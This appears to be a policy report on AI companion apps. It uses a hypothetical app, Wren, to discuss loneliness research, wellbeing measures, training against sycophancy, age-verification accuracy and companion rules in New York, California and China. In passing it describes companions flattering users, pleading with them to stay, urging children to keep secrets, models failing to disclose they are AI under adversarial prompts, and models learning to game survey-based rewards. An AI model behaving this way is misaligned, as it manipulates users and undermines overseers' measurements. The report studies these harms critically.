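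*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found signs that social chatbot use and loneliness each increase the other. When people used chatbots socially more often, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

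*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) reports a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. People who used AI for company were less lonely than people who didn't, but among the users, those who were more dependent on it were lonelier. Because the researchers questioned everyone only once, neither result shows what effect the AI had, although someone could cite the first to sell companions and the second to ban them.

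Matching companion users with similar people only partly helps to show whether the companion caused their distress. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that a team at Aalto University found more signals of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in those of similar users. But the companion users whom the team interviewed often said they had turned to AI during grief or a break-up. A break-up would make someone's posts more distressed with or without Replika, and matching users on their earlier posts may not account for it.

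Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the answer also depends on what the companion replaces. In one experiment Tappin describes, 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking to an anonymous stranger, while watching YouTube didn't reduce it. In Li's trial the stranger did better, perhaps because relief straight after a chat doesn't last two weeks. A companion could help someone if it replaces an evening of videos, but harm the same person if it replaces dinner with a friend.

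Wren's operator can answer some of this better than outside researchers. It can turn on the new messages for a random half of the adults who agree to take part, then compare the two halves after a few months.

### How an average of zero can hide harm

If the comparison finds no average change in wellbeing, 5% of users could still have lost ten points on a 100-point scale while the other 95% gained about half a point each. If the same happened across all of Wren, 50,000 people would be much worse off.

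The team should also report how many people in each half got substantially worse. It should decide beforehand what counts as "substantially" and which groups to examine, such as people who were already lonely. If it searches through 20 groups afterwards, it will probably find an alarming result in one of them by chance.

An average also provides no information about people the researchers didn't recruit. Kirk and colleagues, Guingrich and Graziano, and Zhang and colleagues all studied adults, and JCOTS describes the scientific evidence on minors' use of chatbots as limited. For Wren's 80,000 users under 18, the team is working largely from adult data and individual cases. That is a reason to give these users the more cautious settings first and relax the settings later if the evidence supports it.

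### What to measure instead of time

Most consumer apps track session length and retention, the share of users who come back after a set period. Both numbers rise when people enjoy a product, but also when they can't stop using it. Two Wren users might each spend 90 minutes a night on the app. One looks forward to it all day, while the other has promised herself three times this week that she would stop at ten o'clock. Both look like very good customers in the operator's usage statistics, which don't distinguish between them.

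For this reason, Zhang and colleagues argue against making engagement the main objective. Kirk's results support the same conclusion, since people can keep wanting something they no longer enjoy much.

Better measures assess users' control over their use. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adult users in China about difficulty cutting back, distress when the companion was unavailable, continued use despite harm, and choosing the AI over talking to people. Their scale also includes feeling understood, which is a poor warning sign because a good companion would also make users feel understood. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) has similar questions on withdrawal and on tolerance, which usually means needing more of something to get the same effect.

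Wren could put three short questions to a random sample of users each week:

- "Are you glad you spent that time on Wren yesterday?" Asking the next day matters, because people tend to feel better straight after a chat.
- "Did you try to use Wren less this week, and did you manage it?"
- "On how many days did you see friends or family?" The team should compare each answer with the same person's earlier ones. A low number may be normal for someone who is housebound, but a falling one is worth noticing.

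If 5,000 people answer the survey, about 400 of them will be under 18. If 1% of those report a failed attempt to cut back their use, the team has four cases, too few to tell a real change from chance. The team should therefore survey a larger share of its younger users.

These measures can change a decision. Suppose that in the randomised test the new messages increase time on Wren by 4%, but the share of users reporting a failed attempt to cut back rises from 3% to 3.6%. The messages would be a success judged by time spent, but across a million users they would mean 6,000 more people every week trying to cut back and failing. An operator that had set a limit on failed attempts beforehand would drop the messages or offer them only to people who ask for them, and would accept the lost revenue. The test should run for at least a month, because in Kirk's trial the appeal of a warm model faded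 over the weeks while sadness at parting grew.

Surveys may miss the most dependent users, who may not answer or may not admit the problem. Knox and colleagues want operators to track signs such as social withdrawal, which could mean scanning conversations. This would catch more cases, but it would also involve searching people's most private messages for symptoms, and they say such tracking needs careful privacy protocols. For routine measurement, a voluntary survey is the better choice.

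Developers should also avoid using the answers to train the model. If they reward the model whenever users say they are glad they stayed, it may learn to persuade users to say so.

### Training the model

Training a model on people's ratings can make it seek relationships with users too readily and flatter them too much. Kirk and colleagues found that short-term ratings overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour a few weeks later. Knox and colleagues cite an evaluation that found sycophancy in about 58% of tested interactions with major models, and research showing that even carefully chosen professional raters encourage it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it said had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

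Flattery can affect how people treat each other. Tappin describes experiments, published in *Science*, in which people discussed a real quarrel with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version came away more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. In one of the experiments, though, the researchers had told the non-sycophantic version to regard the user's behaviour as unacceptable. That experiment shows that flattery and condemnation have different effects, but a developer needs to know how flattery compares with a fair answer.

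To train a model to give fair answers, a developer can write pairs of prompts that describe the same quarrel from each side. A model that tells both people they are right is flattering at least one of them, so the developer can reward replies that reach the same judgement whoever is asking. Raters can judge whole conversations instead of single replies, and the developer can ask some users a week later whether the advice helped. Session length and return visits should not count towards the reward.

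For a user like Dana, who thought her friends would call her stupid for failing an exam, the trained companion might say, "Failing an exam doesn't make you stupid. Have your friends ever said anything like that?" This is still kind, but it doesn't make up reasons to think badly of her friends.

Developers can go too far in reducing a companion's warmth. In Kirk's trial, 15.8% of people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions. A companion can be friendly while it disagrees, and a developer who treats all warmth as sycophancy will make a product that upsets some people.

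The New York State Senate's text of S9051B includes, in its list of unsafe features, outputs that optimise engagement at the expense of the companion's safety guardrails. The law does not forbid a company to make its product engaging.

Training scores commonly combine goals by adding and subtracting points, which can favour replies that break guardrails. Suppose a score adds points for engagement and subtracts five for breaking a guardrail. A reply that breaks the guardrail but gains six points for engagement then beats a safe reply that gains none. Raising the penalty to 50 makes this rarer, but enough engagement can still outweigh it. It is safer to reject any reply that breaks a guardrail before comparing the rest on anything else. Training only shifts what a model tends to write, so the operator also needs a separate check on replies before users see them.

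The rule depends on the operator having guardrails. If a company never set a limit on begging users to stay, a companion that begs to increase engagement doesn't override any guardrail. Other items on New York's list cover part of this gap, including a ban on encouraging children to isolate themselves or keep their conversations secret.

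## Establishing a user's age

Wren's cautious settings for under-18s help only the children whom the app recognises as children. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, Adam's Law lets Wren's operator skip age checks if it gives every user the protections meant for children. The operator must then keep certain defaults locked, including the limit on session length, until it has actual knowledge that a user is an adult. An adult who wants to talk for longer therefore still has to prove their age.

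Restricting every user to protect children is a bigger problem when adults would lose more. Adults using an exam revision app would hardly notice the restrictions, but Wren's operator would be restricting 920,000 adults to protect 80,000 children, and many of those adults would probably leave.

A reasonable compromise is to start every new user in the protected version and let adults unlock the full version with an age check of their choice. New York's S9051B comes close to requiring this. Adults who are content with the protected version never hand over age data. People who want both the full version and complete anonymity lose out.

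### What each method can establish

Asking for a date of birth is cheap and private, but a child can get past it by entering an earlier year. eSafety nonetheless found companion apps relying on it. A user who claims to be 15 is more credible than one who claims to be 25, because claiming to be 15 gets them a more restricted product.

An identity document is firmer evidence of age. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software checks that it looks genuine and reads the date of birth. The software usually also compares the document's portrait with a live selfie, to stop a child from using a parent's licence. This works well for people who have a document and don't mind showing it, but it reveals exactly who they are.

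Facial estimation needs only the selfie. A model trained on faces of people with known ages estimates how old the user looks, without identifying them. The software also has to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera, or a child could hold up a photo of an adult. Even with that check, the estimate can be wrong, because some 16-year-olds look 20.

An operator can also infer age from how someone uses the product. A user who worries about a maths test every week and never writes during school hours is probably a pupil, but could be a teacher. Most users don't have to do anything for this to work, but the operator has to analyse their private activity, and inference works poorly on new accounts with little history. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a study of Colorado's privacy law, examined Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI and found that platforms can also learn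 ages from data in their network traffic. A company that already holds such clues will struggle to argue that it didn't know children were using its product.

A phone or app store can pass an age range to every app, so the user doesn't have to repeat an age check in each one. Discord, a chat platform, lets some users share an age range from Apple without revealing their birthdate. The range is wrong if whoever set up the phone entered the wrong birth year, or if a child is using a parent's tablet.

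Cryptographic proofs could reveal even less. A body that knows someone's date of birth, such as a licensing office, puts a digitally signed record of it in a wallet app on their phone. When Wren requests proof that the user is 18 or over, the wallet computes a proof that the signed date is early enough. Wren checks the proof against the issuer's public key without receiving the date or the person's name. In a well-designed scheme, the issuer doesn't find out that the person uses Wren, and two apps can't compare proofs to find out that they share a user. But somebody still has to check a document at the start, and a child who can unlock a parent's wallet can use the parent's proof.

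Operators often combine these methods. Persona, which checks ages for both OpenAI and Character.AI, describes one sequence in *Verifying Age*. The operator starts with the email address or phone number the user gave at sign-up, then estimates age from a selfie if that isn't enough. A document check can follow if the selfie doesn't settle the matter. The fewest people then face the most intrusive check, although they tend to be those who look youngest.

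### How accurate is facial estimation?

The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025) reports more than 27,000 facial image tests carried out for the Australian government, mostly on school students. In one part of the trial, six systems had to judge whether each person was at least 16:

| True age | Share judged 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
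| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

The age gate let through almost three-quarters of 15-year-olds and rejected one in seven 16-year-olds. The rejection rates for 16- and 17-year-olds are lower in the trial's text than in its table, with no explanation for the difference. The trial also excluded two other systems from these results because they performed consistently badly, so an operator that chooses a vendor carelessly could get worse results.

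The trial has no similar breakdown for an age gate at 18, but its average errors suggest the same difficulty. Estimates were off by about 2.2 years for people aged 16 and 17, and by 2.4 years for those aged 18 to 20. With errors that large, software will often mistake a 17-year-old for a 19-year-old, or the reverse.

The usual remedy is a buffer around the age limit. In the trial's example, a service for adults admits people who look 21 or over, refuses those who look under 15 and sends everyone in between for a second check. In the trial, wrongful admissions of people under 18 approached zero once the estimated age reached 21 or 22.

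Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are less reassuring about buffers. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* describes the first round, in 2024, which included a "Challenge 25" scenario for age-restricted goods. With the threshold set at 25 and good-quality application photos, the best system still wrongly passed 4.7% of under-age people, and the worst passed 35.3%.

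The software has improved since NIST reported in 2014 that the best algorithm was wrong by 4.3 years on average. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* puts the leading system's average error below three years. Yoti's algorithm had an average error of 1.88 years for ages 13 to 16 in October 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*, but it correctly recognised only 57% of people in that age group.

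NIST has kept adding algorithms to its evaluation, and vendors advertise their rankings. ROC (2026) says it has the lowest average error in the agency's child safety test. An operator of an adult service should instead ask how many 17-year-olds pass at the threshold it plans to use. It should also ask how the algorithm performs on poor images, since some users have cheap cameras. *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, from Biometric Update, reports that NIST's results now highlight how errors vary with the number of pixels between a person's eyes.

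Errors also differ between groups. In the Australian trial, the average error was 3.01 years for people with the darkest skin and 2.55 years for those with the lightest. This met the trial's standard, which accepts differences if no group's error is more than 25% above the overall average. That standard doesn't show whether the software wrongly turns away more dark-skinned adults, and the trial's report suggests examining those rejection rates next. The trial also found lower accuracy for some female-presenting people near the thresholds and, according to its report, tested too few First Nations people to draw firm conclusions about them.

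### What OpenAI and Character.AI do

OpenAI started rolling out age prediction in January 2026. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system may use the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long their account has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. If the system predicts that someone may be under 18, their account stays active but moves to a teen version with extra safeguards.

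An adult whom the system has moved can ask Persona to check a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction, but not the images. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once Persona has verified it.

OpenAI's age-prediction system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sherwood News. The Decoder, covering the same report, says ChatGPT has about 100 million under-18 users a week. If the error rate holds for all of them, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults. The error rate dates from before OpenAI postponed a planned adult-content mode, and the system may have changed since.

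Judging the system also requires knowing how many adults it mistakes for children, because OpenAI could cut the 12% to zero by treating everyone as a child. Neither article gives that number. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, some of whom object to giving up more personal details to correct a mistake they didn't make.

Character.AI infers age partly from the kinds of characters people choose, along with other data from its site and third parties, according to Briefly's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. A flagged user can take a selfie through Persona and, if that fails, upload an identity document. PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025) reported that the company had wrongly flagged some adults before verification was available to them, and was telling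 them to submit support tickets.

Character.AI probably failed to identify many of the children using it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises a filing in which state attorneys general counted more than 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18, out of 21.6 million created by March 2025. The states think it likely that the company classed a significant amount of other children's data as adults' data, because it had no adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025. They add that its ban on open-ended chat for minors applies only to those it correctly identifies as minors.

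### What the errors would mean for Wren

Suppose, for illustration, that Wren infers ages from behaviour, misses 10% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults as minors. It would catch 72,000 of the 80,000 minors and miss 8,000. It would also flag 46,000 of the 920,000 adults, and those 46,000 would have to prove their age or accept limits. Adults would make up 39% of the 118,000 people flagged.

That share is high even though the system has a lower error rate for adults than for children. Wren has more than eleven adults for every child, so even a small error rate among adults means many are misclassified.

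Wren can change the balance by moving the threshold, which is how sure the system must be that someone is a child before it flags them. The rates below are invented too:

| Setting | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults' share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only clear cases | 20%, or 16,000 | 2%, or 18,400 | 22% |
| Original setting | 10%, or 8,000 | 5%, or 46,000 | 39% |
| Flag on weak suspicion | 5%, or 4,000 | 12%, or 110,400 | 59% |

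Moving from the first setting to the second catches 8,000 more minors and flags 27,600 more adults, or about three and a half adults for each additional minor. Moving to the third catches only 4,000 more minors and flags another 64,400 adults, or 16 for each additional minor. Wren might accept that if flagged adults only lose a few features until they take a selfie, but it should consider the change more carefully if they lose their companion for a week.

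How aggressive an age detector should be also depends on what the children it misses find in the adult version. If that version sends messages pleading with users to stay, 8,000 children a week will receive them. An operator that makes its adult version reasonably safe can use a less aggressive detector.

Children can also get through the appeal process. Suppose half of the 72,000 minors Wren flags take the selfie check, and 5% of those pass. Another 1,800 children would then have verified adult accounts, bringing the number missed to 9,800. If Wren stopped predicting the ages of verified users, as OpenAI does, it would have no routine way to catch these mistakes. But adults would benefit, because proving their age once would end the analysis of their activity. Wren could stop routine prediction and ask for a second check only when there is strong evidence of a mistake, such as a user stating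 that they are 14.

### The rules in California and New York

Adam's Law relies first on a signal from the user's device. Eichen and Leong explain that California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age during account setup and send apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Developers must request the signal when a user downloads and launches their app. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, so Wren could not ignore a signal that a user is 13 to 15 just because the user claims to be 30.

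An operator may not receive an age signal for someone who opens Wren in a web browser. Without one, it must meet the standard in California's social media law by reasonably determining that the user is not a minor. Under the attorney general's draft rules, which are due in final form by the end of 2026, operators may use facial age estimation, government identification or cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration. Based on Colorado's draft rules, Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy that state's requirements.

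New York's S9051B requires operators to offer more than one method of establishing a user's age. At least one must work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. Methods must also guard reasonably against circumvention, and operators may take a user's word about their age only when the user claims to be a minor. According to the New York State Senate's text, these requirements apply until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect.

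A facial age estimate that requires no document would meet the first part of the requirement for an alternative. A document check could meet the second part if an outside company did the check and told Wren only that the user was an adult. The outside company would still know who the user was.

California's device signal may not be enough in New York. If it relies on a birth year that someone typed into a new phone, an adult signal looks a lot like self-declaration. Until New York's attorney general decides whether the signal is enough, Wren could accept it when it indicates that a New York user is a minor, but ask for a further check before treating the user as an adult.

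S9051B also forbids operators from using information collected for an age check for any other purpose. They must delete it immediately after the check, whether or not it succeeds, unless another New York or federal law requires them to keep it. OpenAI's arrangement with Persona doesn't seem to comply, because Persona can keep selfies and documents for up to seven days after verification, and OpenAI stores the date of birth or age prediction it receives. Operators with similar arrangements should change them for New York users before 1 January.

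Wren would still need to record the result to avoid checking people every time they opened the app. An entry such as "adult, facial estimate, 3 January" should be enough, with no image or birthdate. But Wren would then have no record of when a 17-year-old turned 18, so that user would have to ask for another check.

### What age checks cost

A document check takes away the anonymity that some users rely on, because it links their legal name to their use of the app, even if the operator never sees that link. If the link leaked, it could harm someone who uses a sexual or mental health app, even if none of their messages were exposed.

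Identity documents collected for age checks can leak. In October 2025, Discord said an attacker had broken into a customer service contractor's systems, possibly exposing government ID photos of about 70,000 users. The users had sent in the photos to appeal decisions about their age.

Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* says the company will now work only with facial estimation partners that process the image entirely on the user's device. This leaves no central store of faces to steal. But a determined teenager can more easily tamper with software on their own phone, so the operator needs protection against fake camera feeds.

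Promises to delete data deserve some scepticism. *Private, effective age verification is possible*, from Biometric Update, quotes a preliminary finding of the Australian trial that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how individuals had verified their age, which would require somebody to keep the data. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*, from the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, rejects the claim that age assurance as a whole is "private, efficient and effective". The trial's detailed results support this objection on accuracy, since buffers and second checks would be unnecessary if the first check worked well enough alone.

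Adults without documents have fewer ways to prove their age. According to the Australian trial, First Nations people, recent migrants and younger users are less likely to have official identification. Facial estimation can help them, but some also belong to groups for whom the software has had less training data. A dark-skinned 19-year-old without a passport could easily end up in the buffer with no other proof of age. A digital wallet wouldn't solve this, because the trial found facial estimates unsuitable as a basis for reusable credentials.

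Some users will respond to an age check by moving to a service without one. RoboRhythms' *Character AI ID Verification. Here Is What Really Happens to Your Data* directs people who don't want to complete Character.AI's check to a rival, Candy AI, with the note "No government ID required." RoboRhythms is an affiliate blog, so this is more an advertisement than evidence of what users do. There is little evidence on how many children move to unchecked services after a check stops them, or whether they come to more harm there. An operator can reduce the temptation to leave by offering children a version worth using instead of shutting them out.

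Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that legislators are copying age verification from social media although it was ineffective there. Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Those would help, but an operator can't apply a safeguard only to children without knowing which users are children. Ambrose's objection applies much more strongly to checking everyone's documents than to a device signal followed by an optional selfie.

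### Correcting mistakes

The Australian trial lists a right to challenge incorrect estimates among the features that make age checks acceptable to users. For a companion app, this first requires letting flagged users keep the protected version, their account and their past conversations while they appeal. ChatGPT works roughly this way. Claude, which is for adults only, is stricter. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor and reinstates them if the user passes a check through Yoti. Disabling accounts is easier to defend for a product that doesn't admit children, but it makes each mistake worse for the user, who loses access until they pass the check.

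If Wren flags Dana, who is 19, as a minor, it should tell her plainly that it has moved her to the under-18 version, that this may be a mistake, and how she can change it. Her companion shouldn't deliver the news, because she might feel that a friend was accusing her of lying.

Dana, who is 19, tries a selfie, and the software estimates her age correctly. Wren's buffer runs to 21, so the result is still inconclusive. Wren should then offer a wallet proof, a credit card check or a document check, and explain what each would reveal and to whom. Discord already lets some users confirm their age group with a credit card.

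If Dana has none of these, a trained reviewer should be able to consider other evidence, such as a college card shown on a live video call, without keeping a copy. Wren should set a deadline for the reviewer, perhaps three working days, and give reasons if Dana fails. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Age Verification When the Selfie Locks You Out* describes adults who waited days for Character.AI support and meanwhile could read their old chats but not send messages. The blog is weak evidence of how often this happens, but an operator could easily cause such delays by launching a detector without enough reviewers.

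Customer support should refuse identity documents sent as attachments and delete any that arrive anyway. Otherwise, thousands of documents can remain in an inbox even when the system is designed to delete them immediately, as the Discord breach showed.

Parents also need a way to report that Wren has classed their child as an adult. But anyone could make such a report, including a controlling partner who wants to restrict an adult's account. Wren should therefore treat a report as a reason to check the user's age again, and should not tell the person who made it anything about the account.

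## Setting limits on what the companion says

An age check determines which rules apply to a user. The operator still has to make the companion follow them, which is difficult because nobody writes a language model's replies in advance. Commercial models also tend to encourage attachment. *Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy* (Babu, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark called INTIMA, in which replies that reinforced companionship were more common than replies that maintained boundaries.

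### From a rule to a reply

Suppose Wren's operator decides that the companion must not be possessive. That instruction is too vague to judge replies by, so the team writes a specification with a narrower rule: the companion never makes users feel responsible for its feelings or guilty about time spent elsewhere. The team adds examples of replies that pass, such as "Have a good evening," and replies that fail, such as "I'll be here waiting, as always." A simple check is to have two reviewers mark the same 100 replies separately. If they disagree about 30 of them, the rule isn't clear enough to teach to a model. Specifications also fail when two rules conflict, for example if another one requires jealous characters to stay in character.

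Developers then write training examples, each pairing a user's message with a good reply and a bad one, and adjust the model to prefer the good one. This can change the model's habits, but the model may learn to avoid certain phrases while still expressing the same sentiment. A model trained not to write "I'll miss you" may write "It'll be quiet here without you" instead. It can also apply the rule too broadly and reply curtly whenever someone mentions a friend. The examples should therefore include many acceptable warm replies. They should also resemble real use, including slang, user-written characters and conversations already 200 messages long.

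System instructions are text that the operator places ahead of each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The team can change them in minutes, but models don't always follow them. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested the simple instruction, "Always disclose you are AI when asked." It increased disclosure only moderately, and the effect varied between models and between voice and text. Under adversarial prompts, disclosure rates stayed below 25% and were often zero. Longer user instructions also reduced disclosure, which is a problem for platforms where users write detailed characters. Because models break even this plain rule, operators have little reason to expect much from a less clear-cut instruction, such as one about possessiveness.

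A second model can catch some of what gets through by reading each draft reply and blocking any that break the rules. If this checker has its own instructions and doesn't play the character, a user who coaxes the companion into jealousy is less likely to affect it. But if each of Wren's million users receives 200 replies a week, a checker that wrongly blocks 0.1% of them will block 200,000 harmless replies every week. The checker can also miss harm that builds up slowly. "Is Priya going too?" is an ordinary question, but five questions like it in one evening amount to an interrogation. Showing the checker more of the conversation helps, but it slows replies and involves processing more private messages.

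Tests of single replies make a companion look safer than it is. If one reply in 1,000 breaks the rule, a conversation of 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one breach, even if the rate stays constant. The rate may well rise as the conversation goes on, because the companion's own earlier replies make up more of the text that the model is continuing. Adam's Law, in the enacted text on GovBuddy, covers a similar risk. Its memory rules for users aged 16 and over refer to "the risk of degradation of the operator's child safety measures" and mention limits on long exchanges as one possible control.

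Wren's tests for possessiveness should therefore run for several hundred messages. Another model should play the user and mention other people near the start, middle and end. Simulated users may be more patient and consistent than real ones, so some of their scripts should come from real complaints.

### What New York, California and China restrict

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists S9051B's twelve "unsafe" features under letters (a) to (l). The table compares them with the closest rules for children in Adam's Law and in China's measures, as summarised in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

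| New York's unsafe features | California's closest rule | China's closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Suggesting that the companion is a human or living character, or feels human emotions | No claims to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion | Operators must tell all users that they are dealing with AI |
| (b) Implying a personal or professional relationship, or an authority role | No simulated romantic interest or claims of special understanding based on a unique relationship | No virtual partners or relatives for minors |
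| (c) Personal opinions or emotional appeals | No appeals to spend money to keep the relationship; opinions allowed | No emotional manipulation into unreasonable, harmful decisions, at any age |
| (d) Flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise or flattery disproportionate to the context | No excessive catering that causes dependence and damages real relationships, at any age |
| (e) Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | No encouraging reliance on the companion for emotional support | None |
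| (f) Using health or personal information from over twelve hours ago or an earlier session | Memory off by default | None |
| (g) Deceiving minors about the companion's mechanical, non-sentient nature | As for (a) | As for (a) |
| (h) Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general lists them | None | None |
| (i) Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | No encouraging these, or severe harm to others | No encouraging, glorifying or implying self-harm or suicide, at any age |
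| (j) Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | No discouraging children from seeking help, and no encouraging them to hide their use | The rule on damaging real relationships covers part of this |
| (k) Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child must return often | Operators may not make addiction or replacing social contact a goal |
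| (l) Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | No obscene matter or sexual abuse material | No obscene or pornographic content, at any age |

New York's list restricts ordinary conversation the most. Feature (a) includes fictional characters, so a history app in which Marie Curie describes her childhood in Warsaw appears to break the law if the user is a child. Feature (b) could prohibit a chatbot from saying "as your maths coach". California's wording concerns claims that the chatbot itself is human, which leaves more room for obvious role-play.

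China bans operators from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, however well the characters behave. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any other kind of emotional companion, and parents must be able to block particular characters. Inspectors can check the ban by looking through the characters on offer, which is much easier than reading millions of replies. But a teenager can turn a general companion into a boyfriend within a few messages, so operators still need rules on how companions behave.

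China's rule against excessive catering also protects adults, although its wording seems to require both dependence and damage to real relationships. A companion that flatters someone who has no relationships left to damage might not break the rule. The penalties in the final measures are modest, with fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health.

### Where to draw the lines

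If a user sincerely asks whether the companion is a person, the companion should always answer no. Washington State's law requires reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human, "including when asked", according to Mayer Brown (2026).

Claims to feel are harder to limit, because ordinary politeness is full of them. The worst ones make the user responsible for the companion's feelings. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) records a companion called Alaric telling a struggling user that "it hurts to see you remain stuck", which could make the user worry about upsetting Alaric as well. Wren could let its adult version say "I'm sorry, that sounds miserable" but forbid it from claiming any feeling that the user supposedly caused or could relieve. The children's version can leave out "I'm sorry" and just say "That sounds miserable", with very little lost.

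A companion that says "Nobody understands you like I do" is claiming a unique bond without grounds, since it has never met the user's friends and the same model talks to everyone else. Limits on emotional support need to be more precise. California forbids encouraging a child to rely on the companion for emotional support, but a child who writes that her dog has died should still get a kind answer. The companion could say, "That's really sad. Do you want to tell me about him?" Saying "You can always come to me when you're sad" would encourage her to rely on it for comfort whenever she is upset.

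A rule against discouraging other relationships needs an exception for danger. A companion that can't criticise anyone will fail a user whose boyfriend hits her. The companion should tell her that this is violence and help her find people who can protect her, without offering itself as a replacement for him. Adam's Law expressly allows companions to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

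The clearest case is for banning companions from encouraging users to keep secrets. The researcher Alexis Hiniker has seen transcripts in which chatbots told children "you don't have to tell your parents, you can just talk to me", according to Government Technology. A companion has hardly any good reason to say this to a child. But it shouldn't insist that children tell their parents everything either, because a gay teenager may have good reason to fear being thrown out for coming out. The companion can ask "Is there an adult you trust with this?", which works whether or not the teenager can talk to a parent.

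Romance with children is off limits in all of these places. The companion still needs a decent answer when a lonely 15-year-old says he loves it. It could say, "That's a kind thing to say. I'm an AI, so I can't be your girlfriend, and there's nothing wrong with you for feeling that way." A blunt policy notice would also follow the rule, but it might humiliate him.

For an adult example, suppose Dana tells Theo that she is spending Saturday with her friend Priya, and the model drafts this reply:

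> "I'm happy for you, really. I'll just miss you. Priya's fun, but she doesn't know you like I do. Come straight back and tell me everything?"

A better version would be:

> "Saturday with Priya sounds fun, and you've earned a day off after that resit. What are you two going to do?"

The second reply still shows interest in Dana and acknowledges her hard week. It leaves out Theo's loneliness, the comparison with Priya and the appointment to report back. Its question is about the day out.

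If Wren hasn't verified that Dana is an adult, even this version is risky in New York. "Sounds fun" might count as an opinion and "you've earned a day off" as flattery, and mentioning the resit may draw on personal information from an earlier session. The protected version could say, "Have a good time on Saturday. What are you two going to do?" This is a little plainer, but Dana probably wouldn't feel snubbed.

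### Reminders that the companion is not human

New York's earlier companion law requires a clear notice that the user isn't communicating with a human. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours during it. The law applies to users of all ages. Higley (2026) writes in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* that the law also requires a statement that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion", but the codified section has no such requirement.

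Washington requires a notice at the start and then every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require notices for children in suitable language, repeated "periodically" in long sessions, but it sets no interval. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns businesses that complying with California's earlier law may not be enough in Washington and Oregon.

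In China, operators must tell all users that they are talking to AI, and must repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice if a user shows signs of dependence. They must also give a separate reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. The full text, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), applies this reminder to all users, although Sixth Tone describes it as being for over-reliant users.

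A three-hour interval misses a lot of heavy use. Someone who talks to Theo for 90 minutes every night will see the opening notice each time but never the later one.

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher, published an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* arguing that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument that people in relationships with chatbots generally know they aren't talking to a human, and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond that legislators want to weaken.

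Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminding an isolated person that their one source of support isn't a person may distress them. At the extreme, they fear that someone might think of suicide as a way to join the companion. They point to a young person who died by suicide and expressed that wish in a final message. The message shows that the wish can exist, but it doesn't show that a reminder prompted it.

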